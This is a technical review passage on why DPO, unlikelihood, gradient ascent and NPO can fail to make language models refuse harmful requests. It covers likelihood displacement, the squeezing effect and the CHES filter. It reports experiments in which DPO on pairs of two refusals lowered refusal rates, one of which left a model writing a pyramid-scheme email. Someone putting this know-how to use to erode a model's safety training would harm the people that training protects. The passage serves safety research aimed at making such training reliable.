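A theorem by Chen and colleagues gives the exact loss at which DPO corrects a wrongly ordered pair. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected answer:

c = log π_ref(rejected) − log π_ref(preferred)

Here π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to an answer. The trained model finds the preferred answer at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most

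−log σ(βc)

To prove this, let d be the trained model's log probability for the preferred answer minus its log probability for the rejected one. For the reference model this difference is −c, so the margin m, which measures the change, is d + c. The DPO loss, −log σ(βm), falls as m grows, so it is at most −log σ(βc) exactly when m ≥ c, which means d ≥ 0.

Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, because the margin is zero. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the order changes when the loss reaches 0.313, a little under half its starting value. With c = 50, it changes only when the loss reaches 0.0067, a fall of 99 per cent. A pair with c = 50 is therefore still in the wrong order when its loss has dropped to 0.1, although a developer might reasonably take that drop as a sign that training has worked.

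In Manacá's second attempt, a margin of 10.3 nats corresponds to a loss of about 0.31. This margin is just enough to correct a pair with c = 10, but far too small for one with c = 50. Menezes and colleagues do not report c for their pairs, so the theorem is only a possible explanation of their result.

Chen and colleagues tested how often DPO corrects such pairs in practice. They trained the open models GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run that they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, mostly because DPO widened the gap between answers in pairs that were already in the right order. At the point of lowest loss on held-out data, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than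 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. The order of the pairs improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

Chen and colleagues reproduced the main result on all three models but used only one preference dataset. Many of the hardest pairs also have little to do with safety, because a long answer has a low probability however good it is. In the hardest pair they print, the preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the trained model ranked the preferred answer higher.

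In safety data, length often has the opposite effect, because refusals tend to be short and harmful instructions long. A model can therefore rank a refusal above each harmful answer and still usually comply. Suppose it gives one particular refusal 1 per cent of the time and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over a million wordings of the harmful instructions. The refusal is then about 10,000 times likelier than any single harmful answer. Every pair of the refusal and one of these answers is already in the right order, so the theorem is satisfied before training starts, even though the model complies 99 per cent of the time.

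A developer therefore can't infer the refusal rate from how many training pairs the model orders correctly, and has to sample answers and count the refusals. Chen and colleagues measured quality by the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's text to a baseline. Early in training, the win rate and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, the share of correctly ordered pairs kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening margins too far damages abilities from pre-training.

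DPO can fail because its final target is poor or because training never reaches that target. Chen and colleagues calculated how a perfectly trained model would do on a dataset with several human votes per pair of answers. With perfect training and a middling value of β, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, would order about 99 per cent of the pairs correctly, but the actual model ordered only 42 per cent correctly. On this evidence, training usually stops far short of a target that would have been good enough.

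Yang and colleagues show that even the training target can leave the harmful answer ahead, because RLHF with a KL penalty stops when the margin relative to the reference model equals the reward gap divided by β. If 95 per cent of judges prefer the refusal, the reward gap is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the margin stops at about 30 nats. If the harmful answer started 50 nats ahead (c = 50), the model would still prefer it by about 20 nats after perfect training. DPO on pairs with a single recorded verdict has no such stopping point.

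### Does DPO work once the model can refuse?

A study of Hausa, a West African language, seems to show the opposite of the Manacá result. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated prompts from an English safety dataset. People had corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 were raw machine output. The researchers tested the model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Google's Gemini as the judge.

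After supervised training on the corrected examples, the model refused every harmful prompt but also 40.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding DPO cut the false refusals to 11 per cent, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse during supervised training and when to refuse during DPO.

This is a plausible division of labour. Going from 40.5 to 11 per cent takes a change of only 1.7 nats in the log-odds of refusing. At β = 0.1, DPO still has more than 90 per cent of its initial strength after moving that far. But the results for the original model, before any safety training, point to a different explanation:

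| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness (0 to 1) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT on corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |

DPO returned the model almost exactly to its original behaviour. The original model already scored as refusing every harmful prompt, because its Hausa was too poor to give useful harmful instructions. The judge could only label answers safe or unsafe, and the study counted every safe answer as a refusal. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original and DPO models both produced garbled text about the shop, with no refusal, while the model with only supervised training told the user not to steal them. When a user asked about a Hausa dish, the original and DPO models both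 answered mostly in Chinese.

The training data does not explain the drop in false refusals either. The prompts came from categories of harm, and the preferred answers were safe. No pair rewarded the model for helping with a harmless request, so DPO did not directly train it to make fewer false refusals. One possible cause to check is that the evaluation loaded the DPO changes onto the original model without the supervised ones, which would produce a very similar table. Lemofouet and colleagues blame DPO's loss, which compares two answers and does not directly reward fluent Hausa.

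The Hausa study therefore can't show that DPO changes which requests a model refuses. A better test would use a language the model writes fluently, so that it can give harmful answers. It would start from a model that refuses some harmful requests and some harmless ones, and include preference pairs in which the helpful answer to a harmless request is preferred.

The study gives better evidence about supervised data. When the researchers added the 7,000 machine-translated examples to supervised training, false refusals fell from 40.5 to 24.5 per cent and the language improved. As with Manacá, a broader supervised dataset reduced the side effect without changing the loss. Under DPO, false refusals stayed at 11 per cent when the same data was added. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the added pairs contrasted two safe answers, and that such pairs can even make some models refuse less.

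### Starting DPO from a better place

The simplest remedy is to run supervised training on refusals first and use the resulting model as DPO's reference. If supervised training brings a pair from c = 50 to c = 0, any further gain for the refusal ranks it above the harmful answer, and DPO makes that gain at full strength. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) lists DPO's sensitivity to the quality of the supervised phase as a known weakness.

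The developer also has to update the reference model. If DPO still measures from the old model, those 50 nats count as progress already made, and its sigmoid starts at 0.0067 instead of 0.5.

Supervised training does not always reduce c. Chen and colleagues trained several models on the preferred answers in preference datasets and found that the share of correctly ordered pairs hardly rose. They point out that this training contains no information about which of two answers is better. Training on the preferred answer can also make a similar but worse answer more likely. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions have much less in common, which may be why supervised training worked so well for Manacá. The Manacá team tried DPO only before the safety SFT, so it is not known whether DPO would have added anything afterwards.

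Another option is to run DPO in several rounds and make the current model the new reference after each one. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and repeated or on-policy versions of DPO. To cover 50 nats in a single run at β = 0.1, DPO must train until its sigmoid has dropped to 0.0067, whereas in five rounds of 10 nats each, the sigmoid never falls below 0.27. Manacá's second attempt covered 10.3 nats in 153 steps, so five similar rounds might have been feasible. But each new reference removes some protection against drift, because training no longer keeps the model close to the original. The falling win rates in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggest that this could reduce quality.

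Each round can also use new pairs whose rejected answers are sampled from the current model. Training against one harmful wording may leave many others likely, and new samples show which ones the model now favours. If the model never refuses, the preferred answers in these pairs must come from another source. Manacá's second attempt used the model's own harmful answers and still failed, so on-policy data does not make up for a run that stops after 10 nats.

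A developer can also make the loss depend on the reference model's error. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that IPO could give each pair its own target, depending on how wrong the reference model was. Yang and colleagues propose two losses of this kind. Both subtract an extra amount inside DPO's sigmoid, so that a pair needs a larger margin before its weight shrinks.

In the first, constrained preference optimization (CPO), the extra amount is a constant times the sum of the two answers' inverse probabilities under the reference model. It is therefore large when both answers are unlikely, even if the reference model already has them in the right order. It also grows very quickly with answer length. For a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the inverse probability is about 38,000. Unless the constant is tiny, long pairs will get nearly the maximum weight throughout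 training, whatever their order.

The second loss, E-CPOC, follows the reference model's error more closely. For a chosen lead g, it requires an additional margin of

Φ = (1/τ) log(1 + e^(τ(g + c)))

and uses the loss −log σ(β(m − Φ)), where τ controls how smoothly the requirement switches on. If the reference model is badly wrong, c is large and Φ is close to g + c. Since m = d + c, the c cancels and the loss becomes approximately −log σ(β(d − g)). The loss then depends on whether the trained model actually prefers the right answer, and no longer on how much it has improved. If the reference model was already right by a wide margin, Φ is close to zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

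For a pair with c = 50, β = 0.1 and g = 5, the sigmoid in E-CPOC's weight starts at 0.996 and is still 0.62 when the two answers become equally likely. In DPO, the sigmoid has dropped to 0.0067 by that point. The drawback of E-CPOC is that the reference model no longer restrains training on the pairs whose relative likelihoods must change most.

Yang and colleagues compared CPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two benchmarks of conversational quality in which a judge compares answers to real user questions. CPO won 32.6 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 28.9 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 25.2 per cent for CPO and 24.6 per cent for DPO. A model that strongly prefers harmful answers would be a more direct test, because c is large there and the extra margin should make the most difference.

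## Preference pairs of two refusals, which can make a model less safe

Menezes and colleagues report that DPO left Manacá's behaviour unchanged even though its training figures looked nearly perfect. DPO can also make a model that already refuses most harmful requests comply with more of them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Noam Razin's team at Princeton used DPO to train two such models solely to make them refuse more. Instead, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Google's Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

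### The refusal experiment

The team took its prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe requests, and trained on about 370 of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a small reward model called PairRM picked the preferred one. DPO training then made one pass through the pairs, about 12 steps, with β = 0.1.

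In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. If Llama refused about as often in its sampled answers as it did in testing, fewer than 9 per cent of its pairs can have paired a refusal with a harmful answer. In one typical pair, the prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred answer began "I cannot write an email" and the rejected one began "I can't help you", but after training, Llama wrote the email.

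The loss fell during training even though the preferred refusals lost an average of 59.2 nats of log probability in Gemma and 48.1 in Llama. It can only have fallen because the rejected refusals lost even more. This drop in the probability of preferred responses is called likelihood displacement, and much of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Refusals also fell on prompts held out of training.

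Choosing the winner of each tie at random gave similar results, so PairRM's ranking of refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

The mechanism is easiest to see when each answer is a single token. Before the model picks a token, the network has turned the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token z has a list of the same length, its output vector W_z. The token's logit is the dot product of the two lists, meaning that the network multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The log probability of z is then

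log π(z) = W_z · h − log Σ_v e^(W_v · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred token (+) and the rejected token (−). The sum is the same for both, so it cancels:

log π(+) − log π(−) = (W₊ − W₋) · h

The gradient of this difference with respect to the hidden state h is W₊ − W₋, so each step adds a multiple of W₊ − W₋ to h. The logit of every token z then changes by the same multiple of W_z · (W₊ − W₋).

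Whatever the two output vectors have in common cancels out in this update. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" teaches it only the difference between them, not their shared negativity. If "Never" is more strongly negative, that difference points slightly towards "Yes".

Suppose each output vector has just two entries, one for how negative the token is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (−0.2, −1). Moving the hidden state by five times this difference gives:

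| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Never (rejected) | −6.2 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Yes | +1.0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The DPO loss has improved because the log-probability of "No" has risen by 5.2 nats relative to that of "Never", but "Yes" is now five times as likely as before.

The loss has not saturated either. At a margin of 5.2 nats and β = 0.1, the DPO gradient still has three quarters of its initial weight. A saturated loss would leave the fault unchanged, but this gradient is strong and moves probability to the wrong answer. Changing how the gradient's strength varies with the margin would not help, because every loss that depends only on the margin between the two answers pushes the hidden state along the same line. In a repeat of the refusal experiment with IPO, the preferred refusals lost even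 more log probability, 73.4 nats in Gemma and 65.9 in Llama.

The example leaves out that training also adjusts the output vectors. In the single-token case, that part of the update always favours the preferred token. The team proves that if the hidden state is frozen, the preferred token's probability can never fall. The squeezing effect arises even with a frozen hidden state, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

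In real models, most of the difference between the output vectors of two such tokens is at right angles to the preferred token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" has a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has a length of 3.14.

The team also tested single tokens. Each prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. After a short round of supervised training, the team used DPO to train the model on one prompt for 100 steps. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at some point from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40.

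This reversal was brief. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained most, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. The model ended up giving the right answer, but in lower case. The refusal experiment lasted only about 12 steps, so longer training might have changed its outcome too, though it would not necessarily have moved the model back towards refusing.

### The CHES score

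Hidden states also matter in longer answers because the model has a separate hidden state for each token it predicts but uses the same output vectors throughout. Lowering a token's probability in the rejected answer changes those vectors in proportion to the hidden state at that point, which also changes the model's predictions wherever the preferred answer has a similar hidden state.

The centred hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES, estimates how much of this spillover a pair will cause. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

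CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's log probability. Two identical answers score zero. A score above zero means the rejected answer's sum extends further in the direction of H₊ than H₊ does. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a developer has to recompute it for each model.

CHES simplifies an exact formula in which each dot product of two hidden states has its own coefficient. The team sets all the coefficients to one, on the grounds that on average more than 69 per cent of them are positive. A long rejected answer also raises the score, because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive dot products. For the refusal data, the team therefore used a version that replaces the sums with averages.

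To test the score, the team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public datasets of general chat preferences. It took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, the sets with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers in every model tested. Training on the lowest-scoring set raised that probability.

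In the same test, two other measures, edit distance and the dot product of the two answers' final hidden states, failed to identify the pairs that caused the falls. Edit distance is the number of changes that turn one text into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement.

CHES predicts how much probability the preferred answer loses, but not which answers gain it, which the team writes is hard to describe in general. A high score therefore signals a risk of displacement, which may be harmless if the probability goes to other good answers.

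### Three remedies for the refusal data

The team tried three ways to stop the refusal rate from falling. The first was to keep only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. The second was to add a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred answer. The third was to replace the models' own answers with human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, always pairing a refusal with a harmful answer.

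| Training | Change in preferred answers, Gemma (nats) | Change in preferred answers, Llama (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most clearly |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

All three worked, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

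Training on the filtered dataset made Gemma refuse more, even though the log-probability of the preferred refusals fell by 45.7 nats. On the full dataset it fell by 59.2 nats, and Gemma refused much less. The likely reason is that the filter mostly kept pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. When the refusal in such a pair loses probability, the harmful answer loses more, and other refusals can gain the probability that these two lose.

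A developer therefore can't reliably use the preferred answer's log probability to detect that training is making a model less safe. Gemma's logged reward for those answers would be negative in both runs, at about −5.9 in the harmful one and −4.6 in the successful one, whereas refusal rates would immediately distinguish the two.

The comparison was not fully controlled. The filtered run used far fewer pairs, although less training alone would not make refusals rise. The run on human-labelled pairs used one fifth the learning rate of the others. It would also help to test a simpler filter that drops every pair whose two answers have the same label. A developer with a refusal judge could apply it without computing hidden states.

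Pairs of two refusals become more common as a model gets safer. If a model refuses a given prompt 60 per cent of the time, two independent samples are both refusals in 36 per cent of cases and differ in 48 per cent. If it refuses 95 per cent of the time, they are both refusals in 90 per cent of cases and differ in less than 10 per cent. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers can help a model that rarely refuses, but as the model improves, they produce more pairs of two refusals, which can make it less safe unless the developer discards them.

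### Other models and on-policy training

Later work has found displacement in other settings, though mostly without measuring refusals. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO the average log probability of preferred answers falls on test data as well as on the training pairs.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that spillover between pairs may be another cause. In its experiments, a training step that raised the probability of one answer also raised the probability of close paraphrases. Refusal data seems especially prone to this spillover, because a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" may be the preferred answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. For single-token answers, Razin's team proves that such contradictions lower the probability of the preferred answer.

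Researchers disagree about whether displacement is a fault. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) treats it as part of learning broad preferences. On this account, general instruction-following allows many kinds of good answer, so a model that learns it spreads its probability more widely, and the answers it previously favoured become less likely. That may well be right for ordinary chat, but it is less reassuring for harmful requests, where the alternatives to a refusal include doing what the user asked.

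*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes changing the loss instead of the data. Its loss, SquaredPO, reduced the fall in the probability of preferred answers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not remove it.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that refusals rose at each stage of training the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, reaching 18.6 per cent after DPO. DPO therefore need not reduce refusals at that size. However, the study does not test the case that went wrong in the smaller models, because its questions were about culturally sensitive subjects, not harmful requests, and the training data was not a set of near-identical refusals. Razin's team also does not claim that the harmful form of displacement happens everywhere.

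On-policy data does not prevent the problem, since Gemma and Llama wrote their own pairs before training began. A related effect appears in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers during training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on mathematics problems with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each problem, they sampled eight answers, made one update, measured how much more likely the correct answers had become, and then reset the model.

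Some correct answers gained little probability, and others lost some. When the researchers stopped pushing down the probability of wrong answers, many correct answers gained several times as much. They call the effect lazy likelihood displacement because it includes gains that are too small as well as losses.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the same effect to training collapse in models that learn to use search tools. It names two causes: wrong answers to which the model already gave low probability, and wrong answers that resemble correct ones. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that GRPO concentrates its downward push on the few wrong answers it samples. The model learns to avoid those particular texts, and correct answers that share features with them also become less likely.

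If GRPO samples a group of eight refusals and the scorer only records whether an answer refuses, all eight get the same score and the group produces no gradient. But if a reward model scores them slightly differently, GRPO scales up that trivial preference into a full-sized update.

### What this means for subtle faults

A subtle fault produces pairs of similar answers. For example, two versions of a program may differ only in that one lacks a line checking the user's input. The text before that line is identical in both, so its log probabilities cancel and DPO has no effect there. The code after it is also the same, but the hidden states differ slightly, and the loss raises the code's probability in one answer and lowers it in the other. Only a small part of the gradient concerns the missing check.

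Filtering by similarity would tend to discard these pairs. That does little harm with refusals, because the choice between two polite refusals hardly matters, but for the program it would remove the only examples of the fault.

There is some evidence that filtering can reduce answer quality in general training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) applied the CHES filter to UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B. Keeping 90 per cent of the pairs gave scores of 8.13 and 13.91 on its two measures of answer quality, and keeping 50 per cent lowered them to 6.16 and 11.93. Computing the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors.

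Another option is to keep similar pairs but push the rejected answer down less. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in DPO by the gap between the two answers' rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, two correct solutions to a sum about a printer scored 0.95 and 0.91. DPO cut the log probability of the better one from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4.

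MaPPO suits pairs in which both answers are good. When one answer has a subtle fault, the method works only as well as its reward model. If the reward model scores the program with the missing check almost as high as the correct one, the reward gap is close to zero and training barely lowers the faulty program's probability. If it scores the faulty program low enough that the gap is 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO and displacement returns. Lan and colleagues tested MaPPO on helpfulness and did not measure safety.

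Deng and colleagues adjust the penalty on wrong answers token by token. They found the smallest gains where the wrong answers were nearly right. One example question was how many odd primes there are below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 when listing the odd ones and counted eight instead of nine. Ordinary GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps.

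Their method, NTHR, uses hidden states to estimate how much penalizing each token would lower the probability of the correct answers in the same group, then removes or reduces the penalty on the tokens that would lower it most. In the example, these included words such as "odd" and "prime". NTHR raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics tests from 33.9 with ordinary GRPO to 36.3. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing all penalties gave a score of 39.8, compared with 41.1 for ordinary GRPO and 41.9 for NTHR.

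Applying the same idea to the program would leave most of the shared code unpenalised and concentrate the penalty near the missing check. This would still require a sound version of the program in the same group of samples and a scorer that can distinguish the two.

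## Pushing down bad answers directly with unlikelihood, gradient ascent and NPO

DPO needs a preferred answer for every rejected one, and when the two are alike, training can shift probability to answers worse than either. Unlikelihood, gradient ascent and NPO need only examples of bad answers. Two studies from 2019 tested unlikelihood on repetitive text and self-contradiction, where researchers could measure which faults became less common.

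### Repetition, copying and contradictions

Language models of 2019 often got stuck in loops. To stop this, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages. When it always picked the likeliest next word, 44 per cent of the four-word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text.

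The unlikelihood loss has two versions, each used alongside ordinary supervised training. The token-level version works on human-written text and lowers the probability of any word that has already appeared, unless it is the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes 100 words and the loss penalises those that belong to a repeated sequence.

| Training | Repeats, likeliest word each time | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
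|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| With token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| With sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| With both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |

Beam search tracks several continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model assigns to each word of a text, so lower perplexity on real text is better. The penalties removed most of the loops and hardly affected perplexity. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82 per cent of comparisons.

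The sequence-level version needed only 1,500 updates. Loops consist of words to which the model assigns very high probability, and unlikelihood pushes hardest on those words. Looser repetition changed less. The share of next-word predictions that had already appeared nearby fell from 62.7 to 55.9 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent for human text.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to chatbots and found that penalising one fault could make a related one worse. On a dataset of conversations about encyclopedia passages, penalising phrases copied from the context cut copying from 44.1 to 22.9 per cent, but the model's repetition of its own phrases rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent. Penalising self-repetition nearly eliminated it and left copying at 42.6 per cent. On another dataset,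 however, the penalty on copying also cut self-repetition by two thirds.

Li and colleagues collected about 110,000 bad examples in which one sentence contradicts an earlier one. Training against these examples raised the share of isolated test pairs in which the model rated a neutral sentence as likelier than a contradiction from 18 to 78 per cent. In full conversations, the share rose from 36.8 to 69.8 per cent. The average probability per token of the contradictions fell by a factor of about 20 in isolated pairs, but only 1.8 in full conversations. Li and colleagues scored ready-made sentences and did not count contradictions in the model's own replies.

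The model learned more than a list of forbidden sentences. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had earlier said that they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said that they did.

### Why gradient ascent destroys a model

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has almost stopped giving, so each step changes the model about as much as the last one, long after the fault is gone.

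Researchers have studied the result mostly in machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The standard test, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The developer trains a model on the full set, then tries to make it forget some of the authors. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat improved forgetting only briefly. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, forgetting peaked at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. The model's general abilities also collapsed, and its answers turned into gibberish.

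A developer could stop training at the peak, but its timing varied between cases with no clear pattern. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that gradient ascent drives a network's internal values towards infinity, so that its weights and gradients grow without bound. Zhao and colleagues, who combine NPO with supervised refusals, also found that gradient ascent significantly harmed their models.

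### How far NPO delays the collapse

NPO slows this down because its steps shrink as the model moves away from the reference model. Suppose an answer is already rare, and a full-size step lowers its log probability by 1 nat. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by about 1,000 nats, and NPO with β = 0.1 by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 10,000 and 76.

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. A model trained with NPO still drifts, but a normal training run ends long before the damage becomes severe.

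The TOFU experiments support this. They measure forgetting with a statistical test that compares the trained model with one that never saw the removed authors. A model passes if the p-value is above 0.05, which means the test found no clear difference. When the model had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO combined with supervised training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's abilities. With more weight on the supervised term, this combination passed even at 90 per cent.

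The supervised term improved both forgetting and general ability, up to a point, probably because it preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The trained model answered questions about the removed authors in fluent sentences with wrong details. That is acceptable when the aim is to remove private data, but a safety developer who wanted the model to refuse or admit ignorance would now have a model that gives false answers instead. NPO lowers the probability of the bad answer without specifying a replacement.

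### Where the probability goes

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland worked out which answers gain when training pushes another one down, and Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes this squeezing effect. A gradient-ascent step raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those answers gets the largest rise.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a harmful request. It usually gives the instructions with a disclaimer, and training penalises only the plain instructions. With a step size of 1 on the logits, the probabilities change as follows:

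| Answer | Before | First change in logit | After 1 step | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with disclaimer | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Short refusal | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Refusal with helpline number | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Plain instructions (penalised) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

Both refusals become less likely even though their logits rise. Before normalisation, a rise of 0.15 multiplies an answer's probability by e^0.15, or 1.16, and a rise of 0.80 multiplies it by 2.23. The four results add up to 2.00, so the softmax divides each by 2.00. Only the disclaimed instructions were multiplied by more than 2.00, so only they become more likely. The first step lowers the probability of the plain instructions by less than 1 percentage point and that of the refusals by about 8.

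Now suppose the short refusal starts at 0.80 and the disclaimed instructions at 0.15. After three steps of the same arithmetic, the model gives the short refusal 98 per cent of the time and the disclaimed instructions less than 2 per cent. Squeezing therefore helps when the model already usually refuses a request and hurts when its most likely answer is another harmful one.

NPO doesn't prevent this. In the first example, three NPO steps with β = 0.1 reduce the two refusals from 19 per cent to 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent under gradient ascent. By then the plain instructions have lost only about 5 nats, too little for NPO's push to weaken much. NPO protects against training for hundreds of steps too many, but squeezing can cause damage within a few steps.

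Unlikelihood avoids the problem because it barely affects rare answers, so it works well on common faults but hardly corrects rare ones. One unlikelihood step on the plain instructions changes every probability by less than 0.002. One step on the disclaimed instructions, which the model actually gives, raises the probability of the two refusals from 19 to 46 per cent.

### Squeezing in long answers

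Pushing up a preferred answer equally hard cancels the squeezing if both answers are single tokens. The two pushes move all other logits by equal and opposite amounts, so only the preferred and rejected tokens' logits change. In longer answers, the cancellation is exact only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts each token from different preceding text, and the squeezing builds up along the rejected answer.

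Ren's thesis tests this on a tiny model with a 16-token vocabulary, trained on random sequences. Training only on preferred sequences flattened the model's predictions. Training on both preferred and rejected sequences made the predictions more concentrated, even though the pushes up and down were equally strong.

Larger models behave similarly. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern when it used DPO to teach models to prefer correct code.

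### Weakening the push on answers that are already rare

Several recent methods keep the comparison with a preferred answer but weaken the downward push once the rejected answer is unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in DPO by a cooling weight that depends on the model's average log probability per token for that answer. The weight is close to 1 when the rejected answer is still fairly likely and close to 0 when it is very unlikely. DPO's own weight falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so it can stay large for a very unlikely rejected answer if the margin is still small.

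On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that handles text and images, their method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for supervised training. They did not test harmful requests.

Mouiche and Bahi use a gate of the form

g = σ(50(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The gate lets through 92 per cent of the rejected answer's term when s is 0.15, half at 0.10 and less than 1 per cent as s approaches zero. Because the gate also makes the measured margin smaller, the loss saturates later and goes on raising the preferred answer.

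| Training on Pythia-410M | Gain in margin (nats) | Preferred answers (nats) | Unrelated answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extended supervised training | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
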